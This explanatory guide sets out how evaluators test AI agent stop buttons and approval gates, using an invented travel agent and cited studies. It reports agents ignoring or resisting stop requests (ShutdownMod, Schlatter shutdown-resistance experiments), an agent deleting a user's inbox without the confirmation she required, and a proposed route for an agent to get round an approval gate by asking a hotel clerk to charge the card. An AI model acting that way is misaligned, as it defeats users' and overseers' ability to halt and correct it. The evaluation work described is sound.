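# How evaluators check that AI stop buttons, approval gates and other user controls work as described

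## What are user controls on an AI agent, and what does it mean to verify one?

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions toward a goal with limited supervision. It can send messages, edit files or spend money, whereas an ordinary chatbot only returns text. The results can be uneven. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent found drinks that employees wanted but kept selling metal cubes below cost. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

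User controls are the interface functions that let a person limit, approve, pause or stop what an agent does. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the launch announcement for an agent that works through its own virtual computer, OpenAI promises that the agent "requests permission before taking actions of consequence" and that the user can interrupt it, take over its browser or stop a task at any point.

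A software travel agent, invented here as an example, makes similar promises. A customer types "three nights in Lisbon in May, under €900", and the agent searches for flights, compares hotels, fills in forms and pays with the customer's saved card. The screen has a stop button, and the documentation promises that the agent will ask before every purchase. Pressing the button once and seeing one prompt appear is not enough to check those two claims, because a lot of software runs between the screen and the hotel.

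### The kinds of control

A stop control interrupts the agent while it is working, and a pause control holds the task so that the user can resume it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says, under the heading of interruptibility, that people should also be able to redirect an agent and reverse what it does, and that the agent should be unable to tamper with any of these controls.

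An approval gate makes an action wait until a person allows it. Designers rarely gate everything, because people who see too many prompts start to click yes by reflex. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers. Safe, reversible actions, such as searches, go ahead. Recoverable actions also go ahead, but with a notice and a chance to undo them. Irreversible or costly actions, such as sending money, wait for explicit approval. Every purchase by the travel agent belongs in the last tier.

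Live viewing shows the agent's work as it happens, often with a way to take over. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, the agent pauses when a site requires a login and prompts the user to take control of the virtual browser. Permission settings fix in advance how much the agent may do alone. The system for running scientific computing jobs described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) has three settings: "assist", where the agent only proposes changes; "approve", where it acts but must ask before certain steps; and "autopilot", where it acts without confirmation.

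Undo is the least dependable of the controls because it often needs someone else's cooperation. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* counts sending an email as recoverable, but the recipient may have read it before the user clicks undo.

The controls a product needs depend on the role it leaves to its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by that role.

| Level | User's role | Control the user has |
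|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work; the agent acts only on request or after approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, shares out tasks, can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback, pauses the agent, requests changes; may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions, supplies logins, clears other blockages |
| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs; has only an emergency off-switch |

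They treat the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A product that uses a very capable model can still ask the user before every step. The travel agent is a level 4 product with a stop button. Real products can span more than one level. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of deployed agents, places that product at levels 2 and 3. It notes that the product can sometimes move ahead on its own, as at level 4, when the user gives no feedback. A tester who always answers promptly would not see this.

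### From the stop button to the hotel

Suppose the traveller sees the agent filling in a form for the wrong hotel and presses Stop. The command starts in the interface, the window with the button. It then passes to the harness, the program that sends requests to the model, reads its replies, runs the tools those replies call for and shows the user what happened. The model only produces output. Tools are functions the harness can run, such as a flight search, a browser or a card payment. They connect to remote services run by other companies, here the hotel's booking system and the bank.

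The interface can mislead users even when nothing else has gone wrong. If a label changes to "Stopped" as soon as the user clicks, it shows only that the user clicked, because the message still has to reach the harness. Joshi (2026) lists such failures in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, based on building a desktop harness called Crewroom and trying ten others. In one, a status line reads "Nothing running" while a chat is waiting for an approval.

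The harness then has to act on the message. If it checks for a stop only once per step, a tool can start between checks, so it is safer to check before every tool start and every new request to the model. The harness must also withdraw any open approval prompt and halt any helper agents that the first agent started.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, observes that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it, the harness. Once the harness has stopped, it can ignore any text that is still arriving. Problems arise later, when the traveller types a new message and the harness has to describe the interruption to the model. Joshi lists a case in which a stop reaches the model as a refused approval, with advice not to retry. The travel agent might then avoid a hotel that the traveller never rejected.

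A more serious failure is when a stop control doesn't stop a tool that is already running. In tests of Crewroom, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the keyboard interrupt, four seconds into a thirty-second command. The harness immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but in all three runs the command finished and had its full effect. These were a developer's tests of a single harness in a mode without a chat window, so they don't show how common the fault is. They do show that a harness can report an abort that never happened, and that an evaluator who reads only the screen would record a pass.

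The harness does not control remote services. Once the hotel has accepted a booking, killing the browser tool does not cancel it, so the traveller may still owe for three nights even though the harness has stopped. Perez points out more generally that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and somebody has to close each one. The *Singapore Consensus* makes whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs responsible for reverting its effects, but the travel company does not control the hotel.

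### From the purchase to the prompt

An approval mostly travels the other way, starting when the model outputs a request to use a tool. The harness has to recognise that request as a purchase. This is easy if the agent has a dedicated payment tool, because the call names the operation and its details. It is much harder if the agent uses a website by mouse and keyboard, because the harness may receive only a click at some position on a page. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) makes the related point that a narrow agent with checkable outputs can be easier to verify than a stronger one that navigates an account through pixels.

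If the harness does recognise the purchase, it shows a prompt. When the model writes the prompt's text, the description can make a risky action sound routine. The traveller might read "Confirm hotel, €240" when the booking is non-refundable. Joshi proposes that the harness show its own warning before the model's text.

A harness can also mishandle the user's answer. If it keeps a single slot for "the current request", it may apply a click on Allow to a newer request that the person never saw, and an Allow that arrives after a stop may still start the action. The harness also needs a rule for when the user doesn't answer. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* accepts proceeding with a "safe default" when the user does not respond in time. Of the five harnesses whose behaviour Joshi could establish, four waited indefinitely. Testing a promise to ask before every purchase means checking both that the prompt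 appears and that no money moves until the user answers.

Conditions may change while the traveller decides. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a design in which approval updates the system's records, and the harness then checks the action against its rules again before running it. This second check could catch a fare increase if the rules cover price. An "always allow" button, by contrast, saves permission for later actions. Depending on the product, that permission may cover only the same action, a family of similar ones, or everything the tool can do. A traveller who clicks it to approve one airport transfer may therefore turn off the approval gate for every purchase on the trip.

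Even a correct approval can lead to a wrong result on the remote system. In one run, Crewroom reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command later finished. If the same thing happened with a card payment, the screen would show a failure, and the agent might try again and pay for two rooms on a single approval.

### Controls in code and controls that depend on the model

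A control is enforced in code if the harness applies it regardless of what the model outputs, and model-judged if it works only when the model decides to ask, wait or stop. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a harness for personal agents that has both kinds. When the agent tries to use a tool that needs consent, the harness pauses and sends the user a permission request. When the agent lacks information, the model generates a question and the harness passes it to the user. The two may look alike on screen, but only the permission request would still appear if the model never generated a question.

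Documentation can also describe both sorts of control together. OpenAI's help page for its browser, *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, tells users that they can write "approval checkpoints" into a box of custom instructions, and that the agent cannot download files or install extensions. Software can block a download whatever the model does, but a checkpoint written this way is an instruction, so unless the harness enforces it separately, it works only when the model follows it.

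The weakness of an instruction, according to Perez, is that a model treats it as one more consideration to weigh. Perez cites, among other evidence, experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues told models to allow themselves to be shut down. Most of the models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved that sentence into the system prompt, the standing text that ranks above the user's messages. The set-ups were artificial, and Perez cautions that they show such behaviour is possible, not that it is common. Even so, the results give little reason to rely on firmer wording as a safeguard.

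A model can respond differently to the same request on different occasions, so testing a model-judged control means measuring how often it works. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) uses a suitable test. In each run, an agent doing a harmless server check received a halt notice after its first or second command, and the run counted as stopped only if the agent issued no further commands. A single run gives very little information about the rate. Suppose that the travel agent's gate is model-judged and that the agent asks before 95% of purchases. If purchases are independent, the chance that it asks every time in a ten-purchase test is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The faulty gate would pass the test more often than not, and over a hundred real purchases the agent would make about five without asking.

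An evaluator can test a gate differently when it is implemented in code, by replacing the model with a script that requests a payment every time, through every route the software offers, and checking whether the harness holds each request. A failure usually means the programmers forgot a particular route. Repeating tests is still somewhat useful, because a stop may arrive at the same instant a tool starts. Joshi advises running some stop tests thirty times for this reason, and one of Crewroom's own stop tests failed once in ten runs, with no cause found.

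Many controls depend on both code and the model's judgment. The travel agent's harness might hold payments reliably, but only those that the model has labelled as purchases. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that Microsoft's Agent Framework supports rules that make the agent refer a decision to a person when its own confidence falls below a threshold. Code may then reliably enforce the wait, but whether the wait is triggered depends on the model, so an evaluator should test the whole control as model-judged.

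### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a control works as described, while validation means checking that it achieves its purpose when real people use it. To verify the travel agent's Stop button, evaluators press it at many points in many test bookings and then look in the hotel's records. For validation, they watch whether travellers using the product notice the wrong hotel in time and read the prompt before clicking Allow.

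A control can pass the first check and fail the second. Perez describes an accident on February 27, 2026 at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the foot of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. The stop button had the marking the law requires, but nobody pressed it until a transit employee halted the escalator. The man died ten days later. An inspector who tried the button the day before would presumably have found nothing wrong. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference, but there was no reported change to the button.

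Training does not guarantee that people will use a control when they should, either. Airline pilots must abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of cases, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures that Perez cites. Feng and colleagues similarly worry that users of level 4 agents may start approving requests without looking at them. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

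Several parties check these controls, with different access and motives. The developer can inspect the code and run any test it likes, as Joshi did in finding that Crewroom failed 14 of 30 checklist items, but it is evaluating its own product. A customer, such as a firm buying the travel agent for its staff, can try the finished product in its own setting, but often has little information because most developers publish almost nothing about their stop features. A hired tester is independent and skilled, but the contract limits its access and time. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It can examine a system before public release, usually by agreement with the developer. A regulator checks whether the control meets a legal duty, such as the EU's stop-button rule for high-risk systems,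 which lawmakers have postponed to December 2027 at the earliest.

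## What do developers claim, and how is a claim made testable?

An evaluator needs a claim to check, and for most products that claim is a sentence or two in a help page or launch post. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, first published February 2026) collects such statements for 30 widely used agents. It records 45 fields for each agent, from where the company is legally based to how a user can stop the agent.

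### What the Index counted

Seven of the researchers read public documentation, websites, demos, papers and company policies. They also opened accounts and looked around the interface where they could, but ran no experiments on the agents. A second person reviewed every entry. Each company then had four weeks to correct its entries; 23% responded, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The entries therefore record roughly what a careful outsider could see on December 31, 2025.

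The researchers found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found no documented stop for four others (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n), even though these run autonomously. The remaining six fall into neither count, so the figures don't show that users can't stop a third of the agents. The controls documented for the 20 agents also vary widely in quality. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

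Published test results are much rarer. Four agents have their own system card, a developer's report on safety testing that covers the agent and not only the model inside it. They are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Staufer and colleagues list outside testing for three agents, Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT and Codex, but I would treat that count with caution.

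Claude Code is not among them, though its entry lists an outside benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. That benchmark measures how well a model resists attacks while using tools, which has little to do with whether a stop button works.

The researchers wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" when they had confirmed that a feature was absent. A product with a working stop button would get "None found" if its help pages never mentioned the button. A product with instructions only in German might get the same label, since the team worked from English and Mandarin documents. The paper's overview chart gives both labels the same colour, so readers have to open the individual entries to tell them apart.

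A documented control may not work. The entry for Claude Code reads "User can pause/stop the agent at any time", but nobody on the project tested this. Joshi's harness, which reported a command as aborted and then let it finish, would have counted as having a documented stop. The stop count also doesn't measure how much control a user has in practice. Staufer and colleagues say that two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, give users no way to get involved once a task is under way, but neither is on their list of four agents without a documented stop.

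Some figures in the *2025 AI Agent Index* have changed since February. A University of Cambridge press release of February 20, 2026, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, reported 198 fields with no public information and five agents with known security incidents. The paper now reports 227 and eight. In the press release, browser agents were missing the most safety information, at 64% of fields. In the paper, business agents are missing the most, at 66%, and browser agents are at 60%. The number of agents with their own system cards is still four, and the version of the paper for a June 2026 conference in Montreal has the same figures on stopping agents.

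The AI Agent Index accepts corrections through a form, but in July 2026 its *Further Details* page still described the entries as a snapshot of December 31, 2025, and mentioned no newer edition. Agents change much faster than the Index is updated, so an evaluator can use it to find out which claims to look for, but should take their wording from the product's current documentation and save a dated copy.

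### What the products promise

OpenAI promised in July 2025 that ChatGPT agent would ask before "actions of consequence". Staufer and colleagues give checkout as an example of an action that needs approval. According to its January 2025 system card, Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

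The Index entry for Claude Code is more specific about approvals. At the end of 2025, the agent needed permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside the folder where it started. An evaluator can turn that list into test cases without asking Anthropic what it means. The entry also describes an auto-approve mode in which the agent takes several steps without asking, so a test result means little unless the evaluator records which mode was on.

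HubSpot Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, leaves more to the customer. Approval is on by default when someone creates an agent, but agents that start automatically, such as when a database record changes, can run in the background without approval. Two firms using the same product could therefore truthfully give opposite answers about whether its agents need approval before acting.

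Other platforms differ in how a person can respond to an approval request. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation, or hand control back so that the user can change the details of an action. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each tool call under rules that the builder sets. When editing is allowed, evaluators also have to test whether the harness runs the edited version instead of the model's original. Huawei's unusually concrete rules for agents on its HarmonyOS operating system prohibit them from disabling the "back" key or the functions that end a process.

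These companies differ most on who decides which actions need approval. It may be the vendor, the customer who configures the product, or the model while it works. Short promises on product pages often omit this detail.

### OpenAI's 2023 proposals and what followed

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, contains many of the details missing from product pages. In it, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues call the ability to turn an agent off a crude but critical backstop. They suggest that companies deploying agents could be required to let users trigger a graceful shutdown at any time, either of the whole agent or of one kind of action, for instance by revoking the agent's access to financial credentials. The shutdown should also reach any helper agents, and the agent should not be able to block it. They phrase most of this as what "could" be done, with possible exceptions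 such as an agent helping in a life-threatening emergency.

Their example of a difficult stop is an agent arranging a meeting for five people that has sent two invitations when the user halts it. They propose that the agent prepare a script in advance that would tell the two invitees the meeting may not happen. They also warn that an agent can get around an approval requirement by persuading someone else to act. For example, a travel-booking agent that may not pay without permission could still email the hotel and ask a clerk to charge the card on file.

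Stop controls have since become common in products, as the Index shows, and governments have started to ask for them. Besides the EU's stop-button rule, a Chinese government framework calls for "one-click control" of highly autonomous operations. Designers have also proposed more than a simple off-switch. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework recommends responses that escalate from slowing the agent's tool calls to a permanent kill switch, and Google Cloud has proposed grouping an agent's actions so that a user can reverse them together.

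Testing has moved more slowly. Shavit and colleagues listed as open questions how deployers should test that an agent obeys its restrictions and how to evaluate whether human oversight is effective. Two years later, only four of the 30 agents in the Index had their own system card.

### Six parts of a testable requirement

A promise becomes testable when two evaluators who read it would agree on whether a given run passed. For a user control, that takes six pieces of information:

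- the trigger, or what sets the control off;
- the actions it covers;
- the deadline by which it must take effect;
- the leftover effects that are acceptable;
- the end state, or how things must stand afterwards;
- the evidence that would show all this.

The table applies them to the invented travel agent, whose documentation says only that it has a stop button and asks before every purchase. The time limits are invented too.

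| Part | Stop button | Asking before every purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The traveller presses Stop, on any screen and at any moment in a task | The agent is about to place an order or ask someone else to place one |
| Actions covered | Every tool, model request, helper agent and scheduled task that belongs to the trip | Anything that charges the traveller or could lead to a charge, by any route |
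| Deadline | No new outside request after 1 second; last effect within 5 seconds | The prompt appears before the order leaves; 15 minutes of silence counts as a refusal |
| Permitted leftover effects | Orders sent before the press; one cancellation message for each unfinished request | A filled basket; a free hold that expires by itself |
| End state | Nothing running, no prompt open, no access to the saved card; the screen lists any order that went through | After Allow, one order that matches the prompt; after a refusal or silence, no order |
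| Evidence | Harness log with times; records from a test hotel and test bank | The same records, matched to a recording of the prompts and answers |

The stop button's deadline limits stop latency, the time from the user's command to the agent's last effect on the outside world. If the agent submits a visa form 0.8 seconds after the press and the government site registers it at 3 seconds, stop latency is 3 seconds and the run meets both limits. If the harness checks for a stop command only between steps and a step can last 30 seconds, some runs will fail. The deadline should depend on how quickly the agent can do damage. If the agent usually takes eight seconds to go from choosing a room to paying for it, a five-second limit protects a traveller who reacts at once, but a thirty-second limit protects almost nobody because the agent can pay before the deadline.

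Some activity after a stop is useful, so the requirement has to specify which leftover effects are allowed. A rule that the agent must do nothing after the press would forbid the message to the two invitees in Shavit and colleagues' example. The requirement for the travel agent therefore allows one cancellation message per unfinished request. It also allows a payment sent just before the press to reach the bank just after it, but the screen must show the traveller that this happened.

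The approval gate claim is hard to test mainly because "purchase" is ambiguous. Many hotels take card details to guarantee a room and charge the card only if the guest doesn't turn up. Suppose a test includes 20 ordinary payments and 20 of these guaranteed reservations, and the agent asks for approval before 19 of the payments and none of the reservations. If only payments count as purchases, its gate recall (the share of actions needing approval for which it asked) is 19 out of 20, or 95%. If reservations also count, it is 19 out of 40, or 47.5%. The agent's behavior is the same under both definitions, so interpreting a confirmation rate in a system card requires the list of actions behind it.

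Under the end state set for the approval gate, a run fails if the order differs from what the prompt showed the traveller or if it goes through twice.

Much of the table goes beyond what the travel company promised. Its documentation never mentioned 15 minutes or a free hold, so an evaluator should mark which parts come from the developer and which the evaluator added. The company breaks its promise if money moves without a prompt, but if a prompt stays open for an hour, the evaluator has found a weakness that the company can reasonably say it never ruled out. The requirement should also name the product version and settings, because modes like Claude Code's auto-approve can change a product's behavior so much.

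### Promises that need more detail first

Some promises are specific enough to test today, such as Huawei's rule about the back key and Claude Code's list of actions that need permission. An evaluator can test Huawei's rule by pressing the back key during many different tasks and checking whether it works.

The claim that users can stop an AI "at any time" is only partly testable. An evaluator can press Stop at hundreds of moments and may find one where the button does nothing, which would disprove the claim. But if the button always responds and a command keeps running for another twenty seconds, the evaluator can't tell from the claim whether that is a failure. The developer would have to state what stops, how soon, and what happens to helper agents and work already sent.

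OpenAI hasn't fully defined "actions of consequence." Paying at checkout surely counts, so an agent that pays without asking has failed. Accepting a website's terms, cancelling a dinner reservation or replying to a colleague might or might not count, and until OpenAI says which do, nobody can calculate gate recall for the promise as a whole. To test Operator's requirement that users watch it on sensitive sites, evaluators would need a list of those sites and a definition of watching that covers whether an open tab is enough and how long a user can look away before the agent pauses.

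The Index entry for Claude Code also says that the agent asks for clarification "as needed". This is the hardest kind of promise to test, because it doesn't specify when a question is needed. An evaluator could write ambiguous tasks and have several people judge which ones call for a question, but this would measure the agent against those people's judgment rather than anything Anthropic had committed to.

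An evaluator can ask the developer in writing to fill in the missing parts. The response Staufer and colleagues received suggests that an outside researcher will often get no useful answer. A company about to buy the travel agent for its staff is in a better position, because it can put the completed table into the contract.

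## How is a stop button tested?

A user can tell an agent to stop by typing "stop" into the chat or by pressing a stop button, and an evaluator has to test the two separately. The harness passes a typed "stop" to the model as another message, so the model decides whether to stop. With a button, code can enforce the stop.

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, ran into this difference in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted Yue's inbox despite an instruction to ask for confirmation first. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (IBTimes UK) quotes a screenshot in which she tells the agent that it stopped only when she killed all the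 processes on the machine. According to her explanation in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent didn't ask for confirmation because the harness had compacted the conversation, replacing older messages with a summary to save space, and her instruction was lost.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the whole inbox, an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete them. All three trace back to Yue's posts, which don't show whether her commands reached the model late or reached it and had no effect. Either way, commands from the phone failed and killing the processes worked, so a tester who tried only one of these methods would have misjudged the product.

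An agent can also obey a typed stop request from someone with no authority to make it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A test of typed stops therefore needs some runs in which an unauthorized person makes the request. Otherwise, typed requests and buttons are tested the same way, although a stop that relies on the model's judgment needs far more repetitions.

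### The procedure

A full test of the invented travel agent, for example, checks it against the limits already set. It must make no new outside requests later than one second after the user presses stop, and cause no outside effects after five seconds.

1. Record the versions of the app, the harness and the model, along with every setting, and turn off automatic updates. If the company swaps the model halfway through, the evaluator has two small tests instead of one large one.
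2. Build a test hotel, a test bank and a test mailbox that accept requests as the real ones would and log the time of each. Synchronise their clocks with the harness, because a two-second difference would ruin a five-second measurement.
3. Run each booking several times without pressing Stop. These baseline runs show what the agent would have done next. Without them, an agent that had already finished, or had got stuck on a login page, would count as having stopped.
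4. Start the booking again, press Stop at the chosen moment using the button a customer would use, and log the press.
5. Keep watching the hotel, bank and mailbox well past the deadline. Ten minutes may do for most runs, but some should continue overnight to catch scheduled work.
6. Compare the logs with the requirement, then compare the screen with the logs.
7. Restore everything from a clean copy before the next run, so that a late booking from one run doesn't turn up in another.

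Evaluators use the test hotel's log, rather than the screen, to decide whether a run passes. In Joshi's tests, the screen showed an abort that never happened. The logs should be stored where the agent has no write permission.

If the company claims that its stop is enforced in code, the evaluator should repeat some runs with a script replacing the model, as in tests of approval gates. A real model might finish just as the user presses Stop, which would hide a broken button. The script never finishes, so if any request gets through after the deadline, the harness failed to block it.

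### When to press

An evaluator who presses Stop at random times can miss the most dangerous moments. Suppose a booking takes two minutes and the payment request is in transit for 0.3 seconds of that. Each random press has a 0.25% chance of landing in that window. After 299 presses, there is still about a 47% chance (0.9975 to the power of 299) that the evaluator has never tested what happens during a payment.

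Specific events should trigger some of the presses. The test software monitors the harness log and presses Stop just before a payment leaves, while it is in transit, and just after the bank accepts it. It also presses Stop when a tool starts, while an approval prompt is open, during the wait before a retry, and when a helper agent is created. Random presses are still necessary because they reach situations that nobody planned for.

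Evaluators should keep the results of planned and random presses separate. If 10 of 100 planned presses fail, customers won't necessarily see one stop in ten fail, because the evaluator chose hard moments. The random presses give a better estimate of what customers will experience if customers also press at random, but they probably don't. People tend to press Stop when they see something going wrong, and a wrong payment is one of the things they are most likely to notice.

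### Work that can outlast the press

Stopping an action in progress is the simplest case to set up. The evaluator makes the test hotel wait twenty seconds before it accepts a booking, and presses Stop during the wait. The run passes if the AI sent the booking request before the evaluator pressed Stop, sends nothing afterwards except the permitted cancellation message, and the screen shows the traveller a warning that the booking may still go through. It fails if the screen shows that nothing happened.

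Queued and scheduled jobs take longer to test. The travel agent might have arranged to check the fare at midnight and rebook if it falls. An evaluator who presses Stop at 9 p.m. learns little about whether that job will still run until midnight passes or they move the test system's clock forward. Another company may also hold a job, for example as a fare alert that triggers an automatic purchase, so the evaluator needs a list of every service where the agent can leave an instruction.

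When an agent has handed part of the job to other agents, the evaluator should press Stop immediately after one of these helpers starts, because the harness may not yet have added it to the list of agents to halt. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for a "stand-down drill" before any agent gets access to real systems. In the drill, the organisation tells its agents to stop while they are working as a team, then checks that they can no longer reach the systems and have stopped working.

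Both checks are necessary because an agent that has stopped acting may still have access to accounts. Suppose the travel agent has stopped, but its login to the customer's card account still works. A stray process, a restarted agent or an intruder could use that login. To test for this, the evaluator can take the login from the agent's environment after the stop and use it to try to make a one-euro payment at the test bank. If the bank accepts the payment, the stop button halted the agent but did not revoke its access.

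The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. That may take more than stopping the agent's process. The NCSC also wants controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its connection to the infrastructure running the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates this interim advice to August 20, 2026, and says formal guidance will follow.

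Other parts of the NCSC's advice make an agent easier to stop. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that an operator can cut off one agent without locking out its user, and keeping credentials valid for the shortest workable time. For example, a login that expires after ten minutes limits the damage even if nobody revokes it. The NCSC also warns that compressing a long conversation can lose important constraints, as apparently happened to Yue, and tells organisations not to rely on prompting alone.

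The advice is mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents. The traveller with a phone can't cut a server's network connection, but the travel company can. An evaluator should therefore test the company's emergency procedure as well as the customer's button, and measure how long the company takes to use that procedure after a customer reports that the button failed.

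If the phone loses its connection, the stop command may never reach the agent. To test this, the evaluator puts the phone in flight mode, presses Stop and watches the test hotel. An agent that runs on a server will carry on. The interface should at least show that the command hasn't arrived, and should deliver it once the connection returns. A stricter design makes the agent halt automatically when it loses contact with the user for a set time. That suits an agent that spends money, though it would annoy a customer who closed the app on purpose and expected the booking to continue.

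Finally, the evaluator restarts the app, the computer and the server, one at a time. Many harnesses save their progress so that a crash doesn't erase an hour of work, and the same feature can revive a task that the user stopped. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* advises businesses to check unfinished transactions and scheduled work before they restart anything. The evaluator should also give the stopped agent a new task, such as finding a restaurant, to see whether it resumes the old hotel task.

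### Stop latency and its slow cases

Stop latency runs until the agent's last outside effect, such as a booking, and the evaluator can tell which effect was last only once the watching period is over. If bookings are still arriving when a ten-minute watching period ends, the evaluator should record the latency as "more than ten minutes". Excluding the run because it has no final value would remove the worst result from the data.

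Recording when the screen changed and when the last new request left the harness helps explain a slow result. The first time shows when the user thought the agent had stopped, and the second shows whether the harness or the hotel was slow. Permitted cancellation messages need their own column. Otherwise, an agent that takes four seconds to stop because it cancels a half-finished booking would look worse than one that stops after one second and leaves the booking half-finished.

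A stop button can meet its time limit on average and still fail badly in some runs. Suppose that in 100 runs the travel agent stops after 0.4 seconds 95 times and after 40 seconds five times. The average is about 2.4 seconds and the median is 0.4, both within the five-second limit, but 40 seconds is long enough for the agent to pay for several rooms.

Slow stops also tend to cluster. If the harness checks for a stop only between steps, they happen during long steps, often while the agent is waiting for a bank or a booking site. The evaluator should report the share of runs over the deadline, the slowest run, and what the agent was doing in each slow run. Five failures during payments are much more serious than five scattered ones, and they are easier to fix.

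### How many presses are enough?

Suppose every run passes. The evaluator still can't conclude that the button always works, but can work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

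p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n once n is more than about 30.

| Clean runs, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Quick estimate, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

59 runs without a failure support the claim that the button fails less than 5% of the time, and 299 support a claim of less than 1%. A button that failed 5% of the time would pass a 59-run test slightly less than one time in twenty. The same numbers apply to latency. If a stop that takes more than five seconds counts as a failure, 299 runs within the limit support the claim that fewer than 1% of stops take longer.

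Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often people use the button. If the travel company's customers press Stop 10,000 times a month, a failure rate just under 1% still means almost 100 failed stops a month.

The evaluator has to choose the number of runs beforehand. If one run fails, it takes 93 runs in total to support the claim that the button fails less than 5% of the time. An evaluator who sees a failure at run 40, calls it a glitch and restarts the count will eventually get 59 clean runs from almost any button. If the company repairs the fault, a new count is legitimate, but the report should include the old one.

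The formula also assumes that runs are independent, and it most often goes wrong because they aren't. Pressing Stop 299 times at the same point in the same booking mostly repeats one test. If the fault is in the hotel-payment code and every run stops during the flight search, the test cannot find it. Runs can also depend on a shared condition, such as a fast network on the day of the test.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a typed request to stop into recordings of agents at work and scored how seven models responded. In one part of the study, Grok 4.6 complied in all 300 tests on software-repair tasks. If those results were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be below 1%. But the tests used only 50 tasks, each with six wordings of the request. If the model's six answers on each task always went the same way, there would be only 50 independent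 results, and the upper bound would be 5.8%. The correct bound lies somewhere between the two.

The researchers tried to allow for this by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the data to see how much the result varies. They sampled whole tasks, so that all the answers on a task stayed together. This normally works, but when every answer is a success, every new sample is also perfect, so the published interval for Grok's failure rate runs from 0% to 0%. That interval doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Even a correct bound would apply only to the kind of task the evaluator sampled. On a second set of tasks, in which agents work through a command line, the same model failed to stop in 7.3% of tests.

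### What models do when told to stop

The full *ShutdownMod* experiment includes 63,000 tests. Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections and cut each recording at ten points. They then inserted six kinds of request, ranging from "Stop now, please" to a notice that someone had cancelled the task. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature to confirm who had sent the request.

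Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on the software-repair tasks, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. Results varied widely around these averages. Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download, failed in 0.9% of the software-repair tests but 11.7% of the command-line tests. In the developers' sessions, it failed to comply with the plain request to stop 18.2% of the time. The wording of the request also affected how models responded. When a request said that the agent had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 once replied that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

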